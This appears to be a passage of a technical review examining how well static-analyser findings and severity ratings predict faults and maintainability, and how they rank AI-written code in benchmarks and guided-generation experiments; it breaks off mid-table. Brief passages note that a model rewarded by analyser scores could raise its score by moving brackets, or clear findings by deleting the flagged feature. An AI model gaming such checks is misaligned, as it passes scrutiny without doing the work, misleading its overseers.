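One study the paper cites tries to estimate a causal effect. Falessi and colleagues trained models to predict faulty classes in an industrial project, then applied them to the same data with the rule violations removed. They concluded that the project could have avoided 20% of its faults. But if a model has learned to treat violations as a sign of long or hurried code, removing them from the data will make it predict fewer faults, whether or not fixing them in the real program would prevent any.

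### Which rules predict faults

The average over all rules might hide a few that matter a great deal. Four companies that had used SonarQube for more than five years suspected this, because their developers did not believe that breaking a "bug" rule led to faults. At their request, Lenarduzzi, Lomio and colleagues (2019), in *Are SonarQube Rules Inducing Bugs?*, analysed 39,518 commits from 21 Apache projects. They trained eight kinds of machine-learning model to predict whether a commit had introduced a fault, given the rules it broke. They then retrained the models with one rule left out at a time, and used the drop in accuracy to measure how much that rule had contributed to the predictions.

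Only 25 of the 202 rules showed even fairly low fault-proneness, and the rules classed as bugs generally did not predict faults. However, the method understates the importance of rules that developers tend to break together, because if two rules always flag the same commits, removing either one does not make the prediction model less accurate.

*Fault Prediction based on Software Metrics and SonarQube Rules* (Lomio, Moreschini and Lenarduzzi, 2021) extended the analysis to 77,932 commits from all 33 projects. It measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen faulty commit a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing scores 50%. Models that used the findings in the commit itself scored between 58% and 67%, and a neural network that used the findings in the ten preceding commits scored 75%. However, only 7% of the commits the network flagged had introduced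 a known fault, and it flagged only 24% of all the commits that had introduced one.

The 75% figure may be too high. The researchers cut each project's history into overlapping runs of ten commits and split them at random between training and testing. The network could therefore have trained on nine of the ten commits in a test example.

To rank the rules, they shuffled the counts for one rule at a time and measured how much the network's AUC fell. Fourteen rules, all for code smells, accounted for 30% of the total importance. The most important was a rule against repeating the same text in a file, which is rated minor. A rule that flags leftover "TODO" comments, rated info, came fifth, and the highest-ranked blocker rule came 45th.

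These rankings partly reflect how common each rule violation is. Fewer than 1% of the findings were blockers, and shuffling the data for a rule that developers rarely break changes few predictions, however dangerous each violation may be. The paper's raw counts show a stronger link between blockers and faults. About 44% of blocker findings occurred in commits that introduced a fault, compared with 26% of info findings, 22% of major, 20% of critical and 17% of minor ones. Blockers rank first and info findings second, as in the table above, but all three studies drew on the same set of Apache projects, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

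The counts can also be strongly confounded. The 455 commits that SZZ identified as introducing faults averaged 874 findings each, while the other commits averaged about 20. The faulty commits were probably enormous, which would explain the gap. Part of it may instead come from one project, Accumulo, which supplied almost three quarters of all findings. Under either explanation, the findings would not have caused the faults.

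### Severity ratings of real bugs

Another way to test severity ranks is to compare them with the importance developers gave to real bugs. Ehsan Mashhadi and colleagues did this for SpotBugs in *An Empirical Study on Bug Severity Estimation using Source Code Metrics*, using bugs from Defects4J and Bugs.jar and developers' ratings from the projects' issue trackers. SpotBugs ranks its warnings from 1, the "scariest", to 20. The researchers matched ranks 1 to 4 with critical and blocker bugs, 5 to 9 with high and major ones, 10 to 14 with medium ones, and the rest with low, minor and trivial ones.

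SpotBugs rated no critical bugs correctly. Its overall F1 score for severity was below 2% on both collections, though much of that failure probably comes from bugs it missed altogether. More informatively, it rated 70 bugs as less severe than the developers had.

For some of the 70 bugs, the warning had nothing to do with the bug. One method in a file-compression library raised the wrong kind of error when given a corrupted file, but SpotBugs flagged it for relying on the computer's default text encoding, a low-severity problem. For other bugs, the warning was right but the severity was wrong. In Accumulo, a database, the same rule flagged a real bug in the handling of multi-byte characters. The project's developers rated the bug major, while SpotBugs gave it the same low rank as every other violation of that rule. The researchers point out that a bug's severity depends on circumstances such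 as how many users it affects.

Developers' severity ratings are also an imperfect standard. The person who reports a bug usually sets its severity, a process the researchers consider subjective and error-prone. In the jackrabbit-oak project, 439 of the 590 faulty methods had bugs rated major, which suggests that many reporters gave the rating little thought.

The study also tested whether properties of the code could predict a bug's severity. The number of lines in a method was among the best predictors of whether the method was faulty, but the worst predictor of whether a bug was severe or mild. One critical bug in a mathematics library was a mistake in a single expression, `-dim / 2`. Java discards the remainder when dividing one whole number by another, so the formula was wrong whenever `dim` was odd. The developers fixed it by writing `-0.5 * dim`.

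### Repair times and maintainability grades

SonarQube's maintainability rating depends on estimated repair times, which people can test by timing actual repairs. Each rule has a fixed repair time or a simple formula for calculating one. *Long-Term Evaluation of Technical Debt in Open-Source Software* (2020) describes a complexity rule that estimates five minutes plus one minute for every point above a threshold. A function 25 points over the threshold would add half an hour to the project's technical debt.

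Baldassarre, Lenarduzzi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Diffuseness of Technical Debt Items and Accuracy of Remediation Time*, compared SonarQube's repair-time estimates with the time that 81 junior developers needed to repair findings in 21 open-source Java projects. The developers were final-year students at the University of Bari doing coursework, and in most cases they needed less time than SonarQube estimated. SonarQube does not specify what level of experience its estimates assume, but people who know a project well should work faster than students who are new to it, so the overestimate would probably be larger for them.

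All 21 projects had an A for maintainability, including JFreeChart, a chart-drawing library whose code smells would take an estimated 77 days to repair.

Even an accurate repair time predicts only how long a developer will take to remove a finding. A team deciding whether to fix it wants to know how much time the finding will waste if it stays. Baldassarre and colleagues cite earlier research in which technical debt did not seem to have much effect on the time needed to add features and fix bugs.

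*Ghost Echoes Revealed* (Borg, Ezzouhri and Tornhill, 2024) compared SonarQube's maintainability rating with the opinions of professional developers on 304 files from five Java projects. At least three developers had judged each file, and the majority considered 22% of the files hard to maintain. When any grade below A counted as a warning, only 11% of the warnings were right, which is worse than picking files at random. Over all possible thresholds, the debt ratio behind the grade had an AUC of 60%. The total repair time, not divided by file length, had an AUC of 86%, and a count of lines had 95%.

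The ratio fails on small files. One class in the study had five lines and three code smells, with a total repair time of 35 minutes. SonarQube estimates that five lines take 150 minutes to write, so the ratio is 23% and the class gets a D. The developers thought the class was fine. One or two trivial findings can likewise ruin the grade of the short programs that language models write for many benchmark tasks. Counting findings per thousand lines has the same weakness.

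All three researchers have worked for CodeScene, which sells a competing measure that did well in their comparison. The poor result for SonarQube's ratio against a simple line count does not depend on CodeScene's measure. But the developers gave opinions about the files without having to change them. They may have judged long files harshly because of their length, which would make the line count look better than it should.

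Borg and colleagues also summarise their earlier work on commercial software, in which developers took 124% longer to make changes in files with the worst CodeScene scores than in healthy files. This is direct evidence that a maintainability score is associated with the time changes take, but the score is not SonarQube's, and the evidence comes from the company that sells the score. Part of the gap may arise because the low-scoring files are longer or deal with more difficult subject matter.

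### Complexity and human understanding

Some SonarQube measures track how hard people find code to understand. One is cognitive complexity, which scores how difficult a function's control flow is to follow. It adds one point for each branch or loop, plus one for each level of nesting. Three `if` statements in a row score 3, but three nested inside one another score 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, because the reader has to keep the outer conditions in mind.

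*An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (2020) combined data from earlier experiments in which people tried to understand code, with about 24,000 evaluations of 427 snippets. Snippets with higher cognitive complexity tended to take longer to understand and get worse ratings from readers. This is better evidence than the repair-time estimates because people worked with the code and didn't only give opinions about it. But understanding code is only part of the effort of changing it. A developer changing a large system must also find the right place and foresee what else the change will affect, which short snippets don't test. The earlier experiments also measured understanding in many different ways, and nobody knows how these measures relate to one another.

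### Cleaner and messier versions of the same program

To test whether messy code itself takes more effort to change, researchers need two versions of a program that differ in little besides messiness. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), who both work for Sonar, built six such pairs for *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* and gave them to a coding agent, a language model that reads files, edits them and runs commands on its own.

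The researchers counted the version that broke fewer SonarQube rules as the cleaner one. For three pairs, they started with clean private code from their company and had AI agents make it worse by duplicating logic, adding dead code and merging small functions into large ones. For the other three, they started with public projects and had agents fix SonarQube's findings. Both versions in a pair had to pass the same tests, sometimes adjusted slightly for the reorganised code. In the public project genie, for example, the messier version had 1,262 findings and the cleaner one had 152.

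The researchers then wrote 33 programming tasks. Thirteen required work in one especially complex region of the code, 14 required changes across several modules, and six were control tasks in places where the two versions were identical. The task descriptions named no files or functions, so the agent had to find the relevant code itself, and hidden tests checked the result. Claude Code, running the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted each task ten times on each version, making 660 attempts in total. The table gives the results on the cleaner code relative to the messier code. Input tokens are the pieces of text that the model reads, and they make up most of what an agent processes.

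| Tasks | Tests passed | Input tokens | Returns to files already edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several modules (14) | −2.6 points | −10.7% | −50.8% |
| One complex region (13) | +0.1 points | +1.8% | −20.2% |
| Control (6) | 0.0 points | +3.8% | −75.0% |
| All (33) | −0.9 points | −7.1% | −33.8% |

Cleaner code did not help the agent succeed. It passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the cleaner versions and 92.1% on the messier ones. It did use fewer tokens, and it went back to files that it had already edited about a third less often. (The 75% drop in the control tasks amounts to three repeat visits in a single task.)

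The reduction in token use on the cleaner code is small compared with the variation between attempts. When the agent repeated the same task on the same code ten times, the attempt with the most input tokens typically used about 2.5 times as many as the attempt with the fewest. Of the 27 tasks other than the controls, 16 took fewer tokens on the cleaner code and 11 took more. Token use also differed by 3.8% on the control tasks, where the researchers expected no difference. The average reduction of 7% across these tasks therefore suggests a benefit from cleaner code but does not establish one.

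The individual tasks suggest when cleaning helps. In one project, the messier version put the work in two functions of several hundred lines each, while the cleaner version divided it among helper functions with descriptive names. With the cleaner version, the agent could search for the right name and used 35% fewer input tokens. In genie, the cleaning added helpers around a piece of logic without changing the logic itself, so the agent had more code to look through and used 8% more input tokens.

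The saving evidently did not come from comments, although making code cleaner or messier also changed how many it had. One clean version had about 8,000 more comment lines than its messy counterpart. To test the effect of comments, Trivedi and Schmitt evened them out in four pairs, removed suppression markers and "TODO" notes from both sides, and ran each task five more times. The results barely changed in the two pairs that already had similar amounts of comments, so the markers seem to have had little influence. In the two pairs with very unequal amounts, the cleaner side's advantage grew. In one of these, the cleaner side had originally used 1.2% more input tokens than the messier side, but now used 18% fewer, or 13% fewer after adjusting for the length of the files the agent read.

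Because the researchers changed the code themselves, their experiment can support a causal claim, which the project histories cannot. The claim concerns how much effort one agent needed to change the code. Trivedi and Schmitt did not check whether the agent had broken other features, and they did not follow the code long enough to count later faults. Their agents also changed many things at once, including names, duplication and function size, and the experiment did not compare severe findings with mild ones. The saving in effort could come entirely from changes to a few large functions, in which case repairing hundreds of minor findings would not have reduced the effort.

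### Severities as numerical weights

Anyone who reduces a list of findings to one score has to decide how many less severe findings equal a blocker. SonarQube's severities do not contain that information. If a blocker adds 10 penalty points and a major finding adds 3, a program with one blocker (10 points) scores better than a program with four major findings (12 points). If a blocker adds 15, the second program scores better. None of the studies above gives a reason to prefer 10 to 15.

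Even the order of the ranks is partly arbitrary, because critical problems have a higher impact than major ones but a lower likelihood. A critical problem that does 100 units of damage and has a 2% chance of occurring has an expected damage of 2 units, while a major problem that does 5 units of damage and has a 60% chance has an expected damage of 3. With other numbers, the critical problem would be worse. Within one type of issue, Sonar's definitions imply only that a blocker is worse than a critical or major finding, and that both of these are worse than a minor one.

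The project histories are consistent with giving blockers extra weight, but not with weights that decline steadily from critical to info. A cautious researcher would report the findings by rule as well as by severity, and try several sets of weights to check whether the ranking of models depends on the choice.

Developers can also estimate the weights from data. Lenarduzzi and colleagues advise them to use their own project's history to find which rules are associated with faults and changes. Such weights could improve predictions about code that people write in the usual way, but they would be much riskier as a training reward because they would reflect only association. In the 33 Apache projects, for example, the rule about closing brackets would get a substantial weight, so a model could raise its reward by moving brackets.

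## Grading model-written code with analysers: benchmark studies

Model rankings depend on other choices besides severity weights. For *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*, Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler (2025) gave five language models the same 4,442 Java tasks and ran SonarQube's default set of about 550 Java rules on the answers. All three work for Sonar, which sells SonarQube, and they conclude that teams need static analysis to check what models write. The tasks came from three public benchmarks, but the pass rates below cover only the two for which they ran tests.

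| Model | Tests passed | Lines of code | Findings | Findings per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.0% | 370,816 | 7,225 | 19.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.5% | 288,126 | 6,576 | 22.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.7% | 209,994 | 5,476 | 26.1 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 61.5% | 196,927 | 5,159 | 26.2 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 60.4% | 120,288 | 3,903 | 32.4 |

Sabra and colleagues conclude that a model's test results do not correlate with the quality of its code. In their figures, however, the number of tests passed correlates perfectly with total findings, and perfectly but negatively with findings per line. The amount of code explains the difference. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote three times as much code as OpenCoder-8B but had less than twice as many findings. Five models are too few to establish a general pattern, but the table shows that the best model by total findings can be the worst by findings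 per line.

The conclusion also relies on "issues per passing task", on which OpenCoder-8B does best with 1.45 and Claude Sonnet 4 worst with 2.11. Despite its name, the measure includes findings in programs that failed their tests. Claude Sonnet 4's score is all 7,225 of its findings divided by 77.04% of the 4,442 tasks. The calculation also assumes that the models would have passed the same share of tasks in the benchmark that has no tests.

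### Defect types and severity

Code smells made up 90% to 93% of each of the five models' findings, bugs 5% to 8%, and vulnerabilities about 2%. Dead, unused or redundant code accounted for 43% of OpenCoder-8B's smells but only 15% of Claude Sonnet 4's. Nearly half of GPT-4o's bugs were control-flow mistakes, such as conditions that are always true. All five models wrote passwords directly into the code. For four of them, the largest group of vulnerabilities was injection and path traversal, in which a user reaches files outside the intended folder.

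Between 56% and 71% of each model's vulnerabilities had blocker severity, compared with about 0.3% of its code smells. SonarQube assigns each rule a fixed severity, so these shares depend on which rules the code broke, and one frequently broken rule can dominate them. Sabra and colleagues warn that the share of bugs with blocker severity nearly doubled between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, from 7.1% to 13.7%. Blocker bugs also became more common per line of code, but about 54 of the newer model's 58 broke a single rule, which requires programs to close files and connections after use. This points to a specific weakness in the model rather than a general rise in severity.

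The researchers also report that the share of vulnerabilities with blocker severity rose from 56% in the older model's code to 60% in the newer model's. But both models had 0.23 blocker vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, so the share rose only because the newer model had fewer of the milder ones per line.

### How a ranking of two models reverses

A much larger study makes it possible to separate the effects of code length and failed programs. Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Functional Correctness*, ran Pylint, SonarQube and the complexity tool Radon on 65,663 Python programs by 73 models. The programs came from LiveCodeBench, a public benchmark of short competitive-programming problems that also records whether each program passed its tests. The table compares OpenAI's o3 and Mistral-Large on the hard problems. Lower numbers are better, and the figures per 1,000 lines are calculated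 from the study's averages.

| Findings on hard problems | o3 | Mistral-Large | Cleaner model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pylint, per program, all programs | 9.55 | 7.96 | Mistral-Large |
| Pylint, per 1,000 lines, all programs | 261 | 309 | o3 |
| Pylint, per program, correct programs only | 9.71 | 10.23 | o3 |
| Pylint, per 1,000 lines, correct programs only | 270 | 317 | o3 |
| SonarQube maintainability, per program, all programs | 2.18 | 1.84 | Mistral-Large |
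| SonarQube maintainability, per program, correct programs only | 2.12 | 2.77 | o3 |

If both models attempt the same problems, ranking them by findings per program gives the same result as ranking by total findings. Mistral-Large does better on that measure but worse on all the others. Its programs averaged 26 lines and those that passed averaged 32, so its failed programs must have averaged fewer than 26. An analyser has less to report in an incomplete program. o3's correct programs were about as long as its failed ones, so excluding the failures changed little.

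Counting only correct programs removes this advantage for failure but introduces another bias, because each model is then judged only on the problems it solved. Suppose model A solves 80 easy problems with 1 finding each and 20 hard ones with 6 findings each, for an average of 2. Model B solves only the 80 easy problems, averaging 1.2 findings. B appears cleaner, although A's code had fewer findings on the problems both solved. A fair comparison would use only those shared problems. Huang and colleagues compare averages over each model's own correct programs, and warn that weaker models contribute few programs on hard problems, which makes those averages less stable.

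As with SonarQube's debt ratio, dividing by length can make short programs look worse than they are. Some Pylint rules, such as the rule requiring a description at the top of each file, can produce at most one finding per file. This may partly explain why findings per line often fell as problems got harder and programs longer. For example, correct programs by Alibaba's Qwen3-235B had 5.2 Pylint findings on easy problems and 13.9 on hard ones, but findings per 1,000 lines fell from 457 to 338.

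Neither issue density nor the total number of issues is an adequate measure alone. A model can lower its density by writing more code than the task needs. When two models are given the same task, the total measures how many issues a reviewer would have to deal with to get the same function.

### The same app from three tools

Da Mota's comparison of Lovable, v0 and Replit shows that the same dataset can yield several different winners. Each tool built three versions of a wildlife-tracking app, and the table gives each tool's totals across the three.

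| | Lovable | v0 | Replit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17,081 | 27,583 | 48,411 |
| Findings | 390 | 254 | 463 |
| Findings per 1,000 lines | 22.8 | 9.2 | 9.6 |
| Bugs | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Critical findings | 1.0% | 1.2% | none |
| Estimated repair time (minutes) | 3,771 | 941 | 1,688 |

Each of the three tools ranked first on at least one measure. v0 had the fewest findings and the shortest repair time, Lovable had the fewest bugs, and Replit was the only tool with no critical findings. Lovable had fewer findings than Replit but more than twice as many per line.

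Much of Lovable's poor result comes from one rule, which flags calls to deprecated functions, those their makers advise programmers to stop using. Lovable's apps made 204 such calls. Without those findings, its density would fall from 22.8 to 10.9, close to that of the other two tools with all their findings included. Da Mota suggests that the model behind Lovable learned from old code in which these functions were still standard. If so, Lovable's maker might fix most of the problem by giving the model up-to-date documentation, and the ranking would quickly change.

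The results also varied between attempts. Lovable's three apps had 59, 167 and 164 findings, and v0's had 77, 85 and 92. Comparing one app from each tool could have made Lovable look either cleaner or much worse than v0. Da Mota used the free versions of the tools in May 2026 and did not test whether the apps worked.

### What short programming problems leave out

Most of the code in these studies solves small, self-contained problems. A typical solution reads some numbers, then calculates and prints an answer. It does not query a database, check a password or open a file named by an untrusted user, so security rules have nothing to match. In Huang and colleagues' published profiles of the best model from each of ten organisations, the average number of SonarQube security findings rounds to zero at every difficulty level. They got the same result on HumanEval, an older benchmark of short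 Python functions. Santa Molison and colleagues found no vulnerabilities in their human-written or model-written solutions to contest problems. All the models would tie in a security ranking based on such tasks, and an A for security would not show how securely they write code such as a login page.

Sonar's study found 559 vulnerabilities in about 22,000 programs. Most of them probably came from its third benchmark, ComplexCodeEval, which contains more complex tasks than the other two.

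The benchmark also affects how cleanliness relates to correctness. On LiveCodeBench, models that solved more problems tended to write longer and more complex programs, with more findings about style and structure. When Huang and colleagues repeated the analysis on HumanEval with 29 of the models, those that solved more problems tended to have fewer Pylint findings. The relationship may have reversed because HumanEval's functions leave less room for models to differ in how much code they write.

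Analysers also miss the failures that matter most in these tasks, since a wrong answer usually doesn't break any analyser rule. In their small check of correctness, Santa Molison and colleagues found one solution that repeated its input as its output and another that printed the same wrong answer for every input. Programs like these can easily pass an analyser without warnings.

### Style findings and human habits

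Pylint sorts its findings into conventions, suggestions for restructuring, warnings and errors. On LiveCodeBench, conventions make up most of the findings for nearly all models. o3's programs for hard problems averaged 7.8 convention findings and 0.18 errors each. If o3 halved its errors but its convention findings rose by 2%, its total number of findings would still rise.

Models can therefore rank very differently by total findings than by errors alone. Among the ten models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks ninth on hard problems by total Pylint findings but has the second-lowest number of errors. NVIDIA's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B comes last by a wide margin, with 62 findings per program, 47 of them warnings. Its correct programs have 44 warnings in 47 lines of code. Nearly one warning per line suggests a single formatting habit, such as an unusual indentation width, rather than 44 separate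 mistakes. An automatic formatter could quickly remove such warnings.

Even Pylint's error category may be unreliable on such tasks. Claude Opus 4's correct solutions to easy problems averaged 0.35 Pylint errors each, although Pylint reserves this category for definite mistakes. One possible reason is that the benchmark's test program imports common libraries before it runs a solution, while Pylint checks only the solution and reports the missing imports.

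Tool makers chose these rules for human programmers, and the same finding can mean something different in a model's code. SonarQube reported 661 empty classes in OpenCoder-8B's Java code, about a sixth of all findings for that model, and 531 in GPT-4o's. An empty class in a human's project is often a leftover. But Sabra and colleagues asked for files that compile, and a model that refers to a class from a project it has no access to may add an empty one to make the file compile on its own. The finding would then reflect how the researchers set the task.

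### Human code against model code

The same problem affects comparisons between models and people. Santa Molison and colleagues compared GPT-4o's answers with human programs from APPS, a collection of 10,000 programming problems with solutions that people had posted on contest and practice websites. They tested the model when it saw only the problem, when it also saw sample solutions, and after extra training on 240 problems and their answers. They conclude that model-written code has fewer bugs and usually takes less time to fix.

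The human-written programs were by far the least reliable by SonarQube's count, with 83% to 95% of all the bugs found at each level of difficulty. Most of those bugs had blocker severity. But the results were very different when the researchers ran 15 programs from each group on test cases.

| Group | Programs that passed, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Human | 15 |
| GPT-4o, problem only | 8 |
| GPT-4o, with sample solutions | 13 |
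| GPT-4o, with extra training | 7 |

The group with the most reliability findings passed every test, while the model with extra training, which the researchers rate cleanest overall, passed the fewest. With fifteen programs per group, the difference between 7 and 8 passes is too small to be meaningful, but the gap between those two groups and the human programs is large. GPT-4o's 13 passes may be inflated because the sample solutions in its prompt were human answers to the same problem.

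The extra-trained model's clean record may also be partly an artefact of how the study reports its results. The study gives each group's share of all the findings at a given difficulty, so a group with fewer programs will have a smaller share even if its code is no better. The extra-trained model answered 480 problems. If the other groups covered most of the 10,000, this difference alone would make the model look very clean.

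People who post contest solutions want them accepted, and nobody will maintain the code afterwards. One human program in the study imports everything from a library it never uses, which SonarQube rates as critical even though it doesn't affect the program's output. A comparison with professional code written for a long-lived product could easily turn out differently. The study supports only the conclusion that GPT-4o breaks fewer of SonarQube's reliability rules than people writing for a contest judge.

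### Whether developers agree with the analyser

Szych and Schwerk (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code*, compared SonarQube's grades with test results and human opinion. They asked GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Opus 4 to write a program that reads the DNA of several species and builds their family tree. Each model made three attempts, with the same 14 prompts each time. If a program did not run, the researchers corrected simple errors by hand. They then applied seven tests.

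SonarQube gave all nine programs an A for security, reliability and maintainability. Seven of them needed corrections before they would run. None passed more than five tests, and one passed none. The tests were somewhat harsh, since two of them covered parts of the task where the prompts were ambiguous, and no program passed either. Even so, the grades are a poor guide to whether code works, since a program that failed every test got straight A's.

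Ten developers then reviewed one program from each model. They rated each program's structure, comments and ease of use, and said which program they would choose to work on.

| | Claude Opus 4 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers who chose it | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Tests passed, out of 7 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Code smells | 11 | 6 | 6 |
| Estimated repair time (minutes) | 41 | 27 | 64 |
| Debt ratio | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

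Szych and Schwerk conclude that the developers and SonarQube both ranked GPT-4.1 last but differed on first place, which SonarQube gave to DeepSeek. SonarQube's ranking covers all nine programs, while the developers read only three. For those three, whether SonarQube matches the developers again depends on the measure. The developers' favourite had the most code smells of all nine programs, but the debt ratio ranks the three in the same order as the developers did. With three programs, this would happen by chance one time in six, and Borg and colleagues found the ratio to be a poor guide on a much larger set of files.

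The developers' comments are more informative than their votes. They complained that GPT-4.1's program had a chaotic structure, little documentation and hard-coded values where a user would need settings, none of which SonarQube's grades reflected. The developers also preferred a program that passed two tests to one that passed five, so their votes are not a reliable measure of correctness, and a good evaluation needs tests as well as human reviewers.

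### Veracode's pass rates

The best-known industry ranking comes from Veracode, a company that sells static analysers. It gives models short programming tasks without mentioning security and checks the answers for four kinds of flaw: SQL injection, weak cryptography, cross-site scripting and log injection, in which a visitor's input forges entries in a program's log. In the latest edition, from October, Veracode (2026) reports an average pass rate of 62%, up from 56% in the previous edition in July. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol share first place at 73%.

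Veracode judges the answers with its own scanner, so a pass means only that the scanner did not report the flaw, not that the code does what the task asked. For example, an answer that never writes to the log cannot fail for log injection. Veracode separately reports that nearly all the answers compile, but this doesn't show that they do what was asked.

A scanner's errors enter the pass rate from both sides:

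pass rate = safe share × (1 − false alarm rate) + unsafe share × miss rate

Suppose 30% of the answers to a group of tasks are safe, the scanner flags 60% of those by mistake, and it misses no real flaws. The pass rate is then 0.30 × 0.40, or 12%. The pass rate would also be 12% if only 12% of the answers were safe and the scanner made no mistakes. Telling these cases apart would require attacking the programs or having experts read them. If the scanner's errors affected all models equally, the ranking of the models could still be correct, but a model that protects its code in an unusual way may get more false alarms than one that uses methods the scanner recognises.

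In *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (2026), Vonk, a developer who builds his website with Claude, could not reconcile the October figures. The table shows the pass rate for each kind of flaw.

| Flaw | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12% | 12.6% |

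With equal weights, these categories average 49% in July and 50% in October, a rise of about one point rather than six. But the headline average matches the 18 models' individual scores, as Vonk notes, so Veracode may weight the categories unequally or use more tasks in some than in others. The October edition also covers a different set of models from July's 11, so the average can rise without any single model improving.

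The top score of 73% is a smaller improvement than Veracode suggests. Veracode says it broke a previous high of 68%, but a year earlier Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini on a benchmark of 80 tasks. If the October edition also used 80 tasks and ran each once, one task is worth 1.25 points, which is more than the difference between 72% and 73%.

An overall pass rate also treats all four flaws as equally serious. A forged log entry can hide an attack, while SQL injection can expose the whole database. The rates for each flaw are more useful. They suggest that current models usually avoid SQL injection without being told to, and that developers should carefully check any code that puts a visitor's text into a web page.

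### Uses of an analyser ranking

A company that requires code to pass SonarQube before release can use a ranking quite directly. If the tasks resemble its own work and the rules match its settings, findings per completed task predict how many findings its programmers will have to clear. Even pointless findings count, because the programmers must deal with them too. A company that starts with existing projects has more reason for caution, since nearly all the benchmark code above was written from scratch, while deployed agents mostly edit other people's code.

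Results for individual rules also help model developers. They can check the 204 outdated calls in Lovable's apps, or the unclosed files in Claude Sonnet 4's code, by reading the flagged lines, and they can fix the cause without deciding how many minor findings equal a blocker.

Showing that one model writes more secure or more reliable code also requires an independent oracle, several attempts per task, a comparison on the tasks both models solved, and results with and without the most common style rules. None of the studies above does all of this. The claim is weaker still if a developer has already used the same analyser to correct the model's output, because the score then partly measures how well the model responded to that analyser's feedback.

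## Giving findings to a model while it writes: controlled experiments

A developer can show an analyser's findings to a model and ask it to revise the code. The experiments below do this without training the model. The guiding analyser's own count of findings cannot establish whether the code improved, so the most informative results come from an independent oracle.

In one experiment without such an oracle, researchers in Upper Austria gave a model 50 programming prompts, ran SonarQube on each program and returned the findings to the model for up to five rounds. The model cleared every finding in 94% of the runs, after 1.34 rounds on average. The researchers recorded the number, type and severity of the findings and the number of rounds. Deleting the feature that triggered a finding would also have cleared it, so the result shows that a model can clear SonarQube's findings quickly, but not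 that the programs still worked as intended.

*Can LLMs Patch Security Issues?* (Alrashedy, Aljasser and colleagues, 2023) used a second analyser as a partial check. In its method, Feedback-Driven Security Patching (FDSP), Bandit examines a program and the model uses the report to propose several solutions, such as passing a value to the database as a parameter. The model then tries each solution over several rounds until Bandit reports nothing. The table shows the share of GPT-4's programs in which each analyser found a flaw, for 470 tasks from the programming forum Stack Overflow.

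| | Bandit | CodeQL |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 40.2% | 17.9% |
| Model asked to find and fix security issues, no analyser | 25.1% | 9.6% |
| Bandit's report returned to the model | 9.3% | 9.1% |
| FDSP | 7.4% | 7.7% |

FDSP did far better than simply asking the model to check its code when measured by Bandit's count, but by CodeQL's count, simply asking achieved about four fifths of FDSP's improvement. Alrashedy and colleagues did not test whether the repaired programs still worked, because most interact with databases or operating systems and are hard to test. They acknowledge that a security repair could break a program.

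### Six ways to guide a model

In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) tested security and function without relying on the analysers that guided the model. They compared programs generated without guidance with those from six methods, including two versions of FDSP, one using Bandit and the other Semgrep.

The control was the method from *Self-Refine* (2023), which uses no analyser. The model writes a program, then criticises and rewrites it until it has no more criticism. If a method that uses findings does no better than this, its benefit may come from having the model review its code rather than from the findings.

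*PromSec* (Nazzal et al., 2024) uses the analyser Bandit but never shows the model Bandit's report. Bandit counts the kinds of weakness in the program. If it finds any, the method converts the code into a graph of its structure, and a neural network changes the graph to reduce the weaknesses while keeping the program's purpose. The method then turns the graph back into code and asks the model to write a prompt that could have produced that code. The model writes a new program from this prompt, and the cycle repeats until the count is close to zero or the method reaches its limit on rounds.

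Lunghi and colleagues' other two methods, Comment and Steering, intervene while the model is writing. Semgrep runs each time the model finishes a line, if the code so far is syntactically valid.

In Comment, the model writes a comment before each block of code about what it will do next. When Semgrep reports a finding, the control program deletes everything back to the last such comment before the flagged line. It then inserts a second comment, which quotes Semgrep's message and states that the model will avoid the issue. The model continues from there.

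In Steering, the control program deletes the flagged line and everything after it, then adds the finding to the end of the user's instructions. The addition includes a recommendation that GPT-5.2 wrote in advance for each rule, and an instruction to follow the recommendation only if it does not conflict with the task.

Suppose the model is writing `show_user`, and Semgrep flags the line that sends the query to the database. Deleting this line leaves the unsafe string in place above it, and the model may use that string again. So if the same finding returns, Steering deletes the whole program and the model starts over. Steering interrupts each program at most five times.

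### Three benchmarks with different oracles

Lunghi and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, Qwen2.5-72B and the much larger DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. They chose three sets of Python tasks that the analysers' rules suit to different degrees.

SecEvalPlus has 140 tasks based on common weaknesses, many of which have no pattern that an analyser could match, and it tests function and security separately. BaxBench consists of web server applications, and the researchers used 84 tasks that need only one file. The benchmark attacks each running application and counts it as insecure if any attack succeeds. The most common analyser finding on BaxBench contradicts the task description. RiskyPy has 73 tasks, all of them ones for which Bandit or Semgrep flagged a model's solution, so it is the most favourable setting for guidance.

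RiskyPy has no security tests, so the language model GPT-5.1 judged whether each program contained an exploitable vulnerability. To check its verdicts, two experienced engineers independently assessed 50 programs, and they agreed with each other on only 33 (66%). GPT-5.1 agreed with one engineer on 74% of the programs and with the other on 72%. Where the engineers agreed, it gave the same verdict 85% of the time. It was therefore about as reliable as a single engineer, but the engineers disagreed often enough that any individual verdict is uncertain.

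### What the analysers could detect

Before guiding the models, Lunghi and colleagues measured how well Semgrep and Bandit identified insecure programs among those that worked. The table leaves out Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on BaxBench, where it produced only 12 working applications.

| Working programs | Insecure | Flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus, Qwen 14B | 87.3% | 5.9% | 83.3% | 5.6% |
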